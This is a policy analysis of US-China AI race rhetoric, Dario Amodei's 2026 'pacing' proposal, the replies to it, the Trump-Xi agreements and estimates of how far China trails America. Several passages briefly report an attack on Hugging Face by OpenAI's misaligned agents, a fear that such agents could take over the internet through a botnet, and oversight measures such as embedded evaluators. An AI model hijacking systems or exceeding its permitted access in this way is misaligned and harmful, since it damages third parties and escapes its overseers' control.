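Trump also changed his mind quickly. He signed a version of the order 12 days later, on June 2. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with their models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Many of his supporters wanted more regulation of AI, according to Fortune (2026), so he had to please them as well as the lobbyists.

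### Did the story cause the policies?

The history in "When the Chips Are Down" and the Transformer article is good evidence that companies used the race to get what they wanted, but weaker evidence that the race persuaded anyone. Both compare testimony, advertisements, company documents and personal connections with the policies that followed. This method can't separate the effect of the race story from that of campaign money, friendships or a general dislike of regulation. An account built from cases in which companies mentioned China will also tend to miss laws that failed without any mention of it.

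Some cases suggest that the race story was not decisive. Senators heard the argument about China and still rejected the ban on state laws almost unanimously. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but the main reason he gave was that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not people used them for anything risky. Sacks said that R1 showed Trump had been right to repeal Biden's order on AI, but DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, so R1 can't have been the reason for it.

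Officials and companies have also used the idea of a race to support opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to stay ahead of China. Trump's officials still described a race but changed the goal to selling what they call the American AI technology stack around the world, a shift that Phenomenal World (2025) attributes partly to technology companies that could make no more money from the restrictions. Anthropic says America will win by withholding chips, while the chipmaker Nvidia says America will win by selling them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called it an "open secret" in Washington that people can get any policy through by linking it to China. If so, talk of a race may help people pass policies they already wanted, but it can't explain why they wanted them.

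The evidence from the 1980s is stronger, because the director of DARPA later admitted that he had presented Japan as an enemy to get money from Congress. Nobody has made a similar admission about China, apart from the official's remark about Altman's sales pitch. The race story probably makes some policies easier to pass and gives their supporters a respectable reason for them, which can matter a lot when a decision is close.

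### The case against the plan's reasoning

The plan's reasoning could be wrong even if nobody had lobbied for it. Weapons technology usually spreads, so Arbel and Tokson think a country could win a military race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They argue that officials should either tell the public they want this or stop promising victory. This is a fair challenge to the plan's "roadmap to victory", but it has less force against someone who wants a temporary lead, which might still deter an attack on Taiwan, for example.

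Arbel and Tokson also explain why secrecy did so little to protect OpenAI's lead in reasoning models. Releasing o1 was enough to show that models could improve by reasoning for longer. Researchers elsewhere had suspected this and could now stop worrying that they were wasting their money.

They want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does for medicines, toxic chemicals and cars. That would be better than treating every rule as an advantage for China. But officials, who can count car accidents, would have to guess both the chance of losing control of AI and the harm from falling behind, so two honest officials could reach different answers.

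Abiri concentrates on what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win. He rejects all three assumptions it depends on: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

His evidence against a durable lead includes a fall in the American advantage from nine to two percent in 13 months. Those percentages come from chatbot ratings and mean little, but Chinese models lag by only months, which supports the same conclusion. His evidence on the cost of rules comes largely from environmental policy. One review he cites finds that environmental rules generally have only small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. AI rules might work the same way, but a legal requirement to wait for permission to train a model could cost a company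 much more than exhaust limits cost a carmaker.

Abiri's last point is that deregulation creates its own dangers, with cyberattacks and propaganda coming soon and engineered diseases and uncontrollable AI later. He warns that without screening of DNA orders, AI could help small groups make biological weapons. The Action Plan's rule on DNA screening partly addresses this risk, although it applies only to institutions that receive federal research money. Chinese open-weight models are a harder problem, because American rules can't make them safe and somebody who wanted a dangerous model could download one. This is a reason to seek an agreement with China as well, but it doesn't make American models less dangerous in the meantime.

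### Could talk of a race start one?

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology that Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy published in June 2026, brings together critics including the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Kono Taro, a former foreign minister of Japan. As Computer Weekly summarises their case, the arms-race description is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning a belief that comes true because people act on it.

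Liu and Widder described this loop, in which claims about a race lead to spending that then looks like evidence of a race. Rendall and colleagues share the worry and add that groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before.

The Transformer article offers a small piece of evidence that this has begun. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

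But the prophecy has not clearly come true. China's AI+ plan came out a month after the Action Plan and still focused on putting AI to use. China's new five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will explore paths to general AI. Chip restrictions have had a more visible effect on China than speeches, so perhaps speeches matter mainly when they lead to policies that affect the other side.

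### What voters want

If race language made voters less willing to regulate AI, politicians would have a good reason to use it. The nearest thing to a test of this is a 2018 survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Researchers told every respondent that an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. Some respondents, chosen at random, then read one of three short news articles. The first argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

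The researchers asked whether America should invest more in military AI, even if this made an arms race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. People also didn't treat the two policies as alternatives, as their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

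This doesn't settle whether race language works. Even the people who read no article had been told about an arms race, so the experiment had no comparison group that hadn't been. Its questions also covered weapons and cooperation, not safety rules for companies.

Polls show that many Americans want their country to lead in AI, although the share depends on the threshold used. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people surveyed that spring rated American leadership at least six out of ten in importance, and 37 percent rated it ten. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called it extremely or very important. Pew also found that three times as many Americans named China as the more advanced country in AI as named the United States, though many weren't sure.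 Most published comparisons put American models ahead, so some of the public's alarm may rest on a mistake.

Yet most voters don't accept that America must give up rules to win the race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Support was weaker among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. A poll described by Jones (2026) in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* had a similar result, but a campaign group for artists, who are in dispute with AI companies, paid for it. In a survey of 1,040 Americans reported by TIME in 2024, most people chose a middle option, AI development with guardrails. In addition, 63 percent wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to possible adversaries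 such as China, which suggests that voters can distrust both China and the AI companies.

### What the plan's defenders can answer

Defenders of the race framing can point out that Democrats also fear falling behind China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Biden's officials restricted chip sales partly because they feared China would reach AGI first. This makes it hard to attribute the framing to Trump's donors alone. But companies lobby both parties, and politicians in both can make the same mistake, as many did about Japan.

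The military argument is stronger. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why America and China are investing so much in it. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. No government can ignore such weapons, and they are a good reason to develop military AI and defend against it, but it doesn't follow that companies should release chatbots without testing them. An army also needs weapons that work, and the Action Plan says that military AI must be secure and reliable.

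Defenders of the race story can also say that a claim can be true even if somebody profits from it. Altman's claim that China had a Manhattan Project for AI deserved suspicion because he was asking for money, but testing it meant looking for the project. Evidence about what China is doing is therefore a better argument against the race story than the lobbying, which mainly explains why weak evidence spread so widely.

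The critics have interests as well. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project, was DeepMind's first global head of policy. Abiri teaches at Peking University. The Transformer article discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. It also funded CSET and RAND, which, according to the article, were among the organisations that helped convince the Biden administration it was in a race to AGI. Because the article criticises groups that share its funder, it is hard to dismiss as paid advocacy for that funder.

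## The 2026 proposal to slow down and the answer that China would not

For years AI companies had cited China as a reason to let them move fast. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of one such company, Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down. Two years earlier he had wanted an "entente" of democracies to scale up AI quickly. He used "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work could keep up. Companies would keep training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders check that they had.

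The phrase came from a letter that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had signed that summer. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). Amodei thought it was time to use that option.

### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought every AI company should act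 as if the attack had been its own failure.

In 2023 an open letter asked for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei still thinks the request made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using them to solve the alignment problems of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a gold mine by comparison, and thinks that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

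This is a reasonable account of why alignment research has more to work with now. But Amodei also wants time for public debate about how to use AI, and he wants better security and outside inspection. Those didn't depend on having dangerous models to study. Governments could have started on them in 2023, and the companies would then have needed less time in 2026.

### Three steps and a condition

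The first step is to place outside evaluators in each leading company, with access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

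In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, so some of these agreements would need government help. In the third step, democracies would try to reach agreements with China and other authoritarian states.

According to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would require tests for severe risks, set up a global standards body, or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A general agreement to slow AI would be hardest, because each side would gain so much by cheating. He therefore wanted any agreement to have strong verification or to be so modest that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. This partly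 answers Aschenbrenner's objection that the incentive to cheat makes a safety treaty fanciful, since a ban on one dangerous use can work despite some cheating.

The proposal depends on America not falling behind. Amodei wrote that pacing would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", as quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. If American companies slowed by more than that lead allowed, Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei also wanted to make the lead as large as possible through tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

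Amodei now accepts only part of the case for racing. He no longer accepts the speed premise, at least while America is comfortably ahead, because a leader can slow down and still be first. He also rejects the risk premise, since he thinks that building AI too fast is reckless. But he still fully accepts the stakes premise. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argued that Chinese projects would neglect alignment and that, even if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. Anthropic's own paper on the contest with China similarly says that democracies must lead in AI.

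Amodei's proposal is close to Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead for safety. But Aschenbrenner imagined using six months of a two-year lead, while Amodei wants a year or two and has a lead of months.

Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop, but asks what China would be leading in. A better score on a test of AI models doesn't produce drones, which need minerals, factories and trained engineers. He fairly argues that Amodei should have named a specific ability, such as cyberattacks that America couldn't stop, and explained how long China would keep it. His other complaint, that Amodei expects AI to escape American control but obey China, is less fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes mentions China's alignment risks first.

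### The replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and said his company had been discussing it for weeks. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Support from competitors matters because none of them wants to slow down alone, but expressing support was easy.

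Donald Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*, he called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. But Amodei had asked for pacing, not a moratorium. He asked for it partly because he doubted that competing companies would restrain themselves.

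Chinese commentators were suspicious for a different reason. Several experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times saw the plan as a way to contain China and keep America in the lead. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would actually slow down. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fear-mongering and vicious competition would only harm efforts to govern AI globally.

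The containment reading fits much of the proposal. Amodei wants to deny China chips and says openly that the purpose is to stay ahead. That reading does not explain why he would also put inspectors inside his own company and ask for legal limits on its progress. Still, China might understandably not welcome an invitation to cooperate from someone who wants it to fall further behind.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the American critic Karpf (2026) makes a point like Ma's about the companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are causing a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown on terms set by the leader could protect its position. Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself. He objects to Amodei being in charge, not to slowing down.

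Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that commercial rivals can restrain themselves. Scientists showed restraint in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of new DNA techniques. But Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. Embedded evaluators are supposed to catch that sort of concealment, if they know where to look and can publish what they find.

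Others thought the plan far too weak. In November, VOA reported, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei replied to such demands in general terms that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are very large, and said he believes it can be built safely. Anthropic would stop, he added, if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

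He also wrote that Anthropic's "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He admitted, though, that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### Inspectors and an accord

The first of the three steps has made the most progress. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each of which would work within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says these organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask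 for delays.

Inspectors could make a promise to slow down believable, though they do not slow anything down by themselves. Fudenberg and Koh study the problem of making such promises believable, using models in which firms can hold back only if they can see their rivals doing so. Inspectors help between Anthropic and OpenAI, but they do little for the contest with China that worries Amodei most, because nobody has comparable access to a Chinese laboratory.

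On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process.

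Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It doesn't appoint an auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It covers roughly the first of Amodei's steps and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't say who would be on it or what it could do.

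At the same event the president stated a strong form of the prize premise. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he said that one side would win, the other would lose, and there would probably be no second place. He therefore accepted some inspection of the companies but rejected the reason for slowing them down.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington a few days before the accord. Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said AI must always remain under human control. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel to warn each other about incidents.

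The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government still called it AI in its own statement, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The warning channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Communication depended mostly on senior officials contacting one another directly. Meanwhile, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

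Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from China's news agency, in which Xi proposed working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

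This is the easiest kind of agreement in Amodei's ordering, a limit on one dangerous use. It could still be valuable, because a warning channel might stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But none of the announced agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's laboratories. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that America had to stay ahead. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

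The talks are therefore little evidence of whether China would slow down if America did. Amodei told CBS News that this was the toughest dilemma in his proposal. As far as is publicly known, neither government has offered to slow down if the other does.

### How much of China's progress comes from America?

Most people who say "China would not slow down" assume that Chinese companies would keep going at the same speed. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, published an article questioning this. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to reduce wind resistance. Ways of drafting, as the article calls it, include distillation, reading American research, stealing secrets, and waiting until training data gets cheaper. If the leader slows down, the follower loses some of the benefit.

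The ChinaTalk article starts with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail by about seven months. To work out how far they would trail without American help, it uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how AI has improved with more computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this should put America about 13 months ahead. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1, that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The article estimates that drafting as a whole is worth a little more than that, and concludes that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind without it.

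The article considers two ways of slowing down. One is to limit how much computing power companies use for research, or how much of that research they let AI automate. America would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability requires multiplying the computing power.

A rough calculation with IFP's figures shows why. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it should produce a 13-month lead, each doubling adds 3¼ months. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall to eightfold and the lead it should produce to just under ten months. If Chinese companies still recovered half of that lead by drafting, America's actual lead would eventually shrink from 6.5 months to about five. But if drafting always recovered 6.5 months, the actual lead would shrink to 3¼. The first assumption seems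 more realistic, since there is less to learn from a leader who is only slightly ahead.

The other way is to keep developing models at full speed but delay their release for safety tests. If American companies held each model back for another six months, their Chinese competitors would wait six months longer to learn from it. The author thinks this would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. The author acknowledges, though, that this isn't pacing, because capability would grow as fast as before inside the companies. The delay would not reduce the danger from recursive self-improvement, and unreleased models would become more attractive to spies.

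### How solid are the estimates?

Both of the main numbers are uncertain. Epoch counts only released models, so the ChinaTalk article suggests, as a personal judgment, adding about two months to the American lead. This would make the lead nine months instead of seven, but the headline estimate does not include the adjustment.

The ratio of computing power matters even more. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's national advantage at nine to one, but a leading American company's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one. By the same rough calculation, a 3.5-fold advantage should produce a lead of about six months, nearly all of America's actual lead. There would then be little sign that Chinese companies depend on American work, and less reason to expect them to slow down when America does.

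There is separate evidence that they benefit from it, such as the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February. Most came from one company, MiniMax, which concentrated on programming by AI agents. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how many months a company saved.

That benefit may also be shrinking. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If this lasts, China should fall further behind whether or not America slows down, and America would have more time to work on safety. The ChinaTalk article is cautious about this. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and when an AI programs on a customer's computer, the customer can see what it does even if its reasoning is hidden.

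### The best case that slowing would lose the lead

The strongest objection comes from Amodei's own numbers. He wants another year or two before AI reaches critical levels, and he says the slowdown must not exceed America's lead. Suppose American companies would reach such a level first at full speed, and China later by one of the amounts discussed above. The table shows who gets there first if America slows down and China doesn't:

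| China's delay behind a full-speed America | America takes 6 months longer | 12 months longer | 24 months longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (public models) | America, by 1 month | China, by 5 | China, by 17 |
| 9 months (allowing for unreleased models) | America, by 3 | China, by 3 | China, by 15 |
| 13.5 months (no American work to follow) | America, by 7.5 | America, by 1.5 | China, by 10.5 |

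The last row is too favourable to America, because Chinese companies could still learn from existing models and from whatever a slower America released. The truth is probably between the rows. A one-year slowdown would be a gamble and a two-year slowdown would break Amodei's condition, unless China slowed down as well or the lead grew first. Amodei thinks chip controls and better security could widen the lead over three to five years, according to Kumari, but he also fears a catastrophe within one year.

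The size of the lead at any moment is also hard to know. Epoch's seven-month figure is an average, and the gap has been as small as four months. A government that planned a six-month slowdown based on the average could use up the lead before the slowdown ended.

Recursive self-improvement makes the objection stronger. All these estimates come from a period when people did most AI research. If America limited automated research and China did not, Chinese progress might speed up just as American progress levelled off. For example, if Chinese companies began improving twice as fast as American ones, they would close a seven-month gap in seven months, and at three times the speed they would close it in three and a half. If growth were as fast as Yudkowsky predicted, a country that fell behind might never be able to correct its mistake.

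Parrack answers that automated research needs chips, and America has many more of them. He estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because experiments run at the same time are less useful than the same number run one after another. America could therefore give up some speed and still match China. Suppose America has nine units of computing power and China has one. If each used half a unit for research, America would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. The remaining chips could run AI workers and defend computer networks.

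He also doubts that sprinting is faster. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. Time spent on security would also help preserve the American lead, which a spy could erase overnight by stealing a model.

Parrack's reassurance depends on the chip advantage lasting. China might pool its chips in one national project while American companies kept theirs separate, but that alone would not reverse the advantage. If three American companies split the nine units equally, each would still have three times as much as the Chinese project. A failure of export controls would be more serious, especially if Chinese companies also kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips. The ChinaTalk article replies that American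 companies can copy those methods and have more computing power for finding their own.

The estimates make a much stronger case for a slowdown of a few months than for one of a year or two. That case would be weaker if China had as many chips as the United States. Someone who accepts all the figures could still see little point in slowing down alone if they think an extra six months would hardly help with alignment.

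### Would any lead be large enough?

In ChinaTalk's second December article, Qian argues that the problem with Amodei's condition is psychological. When Qian visited Washington, several people said that America should first get further ahead and would then be comfortable with pacing. Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The implied answer was that a bigger lead is always better.

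Qian's explanation is that people judge the lead by more than the quality of the models. Chinese models have consistently been months behind, but people who want to resist regulation, or who are simply worried, can always point to another area where China is strong. Qian examines six such claims, three about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and three about how people use it (commercial success, open-weight models and adoption across the economy).

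Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do, and they have too few chips to let researchers try many ideas.

China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train on much the same data. They also increasingly improve their models after this initial training, using specialised data that Chinese companies often have to buy.

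These are good replies to the claim that China will overtake America within a year or so, but they are weaker over a longer period. A country with plenty of electricity can build data centres quickly once it has the chips, and researchers may move if the most interesting work moves. Adoption also matters a great deal if Jeffrey Ding is right that countries become powerful by using technologies widely. But then a slowdown in developing the best models would set America back less, because companies could keep adopting existing ones.

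Qian's evidence about attitudes is thin, since it rests largely on conversations during one trip and on a reading of American policies. But Trump's statements fit the argument well. He told Fox News in November that America was "leading in AI by a lot", and he has used the lead as a reason to reject limits since he called off the signing in May. If a small lead is too narrow to allow a slowdown and a large one is too valuable to risk, the size of the lead doesn't affect the policy.

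Some lead might still be enough. Some people may have an unstated number in mind, and a serious accident could change what they are willing to risk. One way to find out is to ask supporters of chip controls to say in advance what lead would persuade them to slow down, and for how long. Amodei has gone further than most by tying the length of the slowdown to the size of the lead. But he hasn't said how much of the lead he would give up, and he also wants the lead to be as large as possible.
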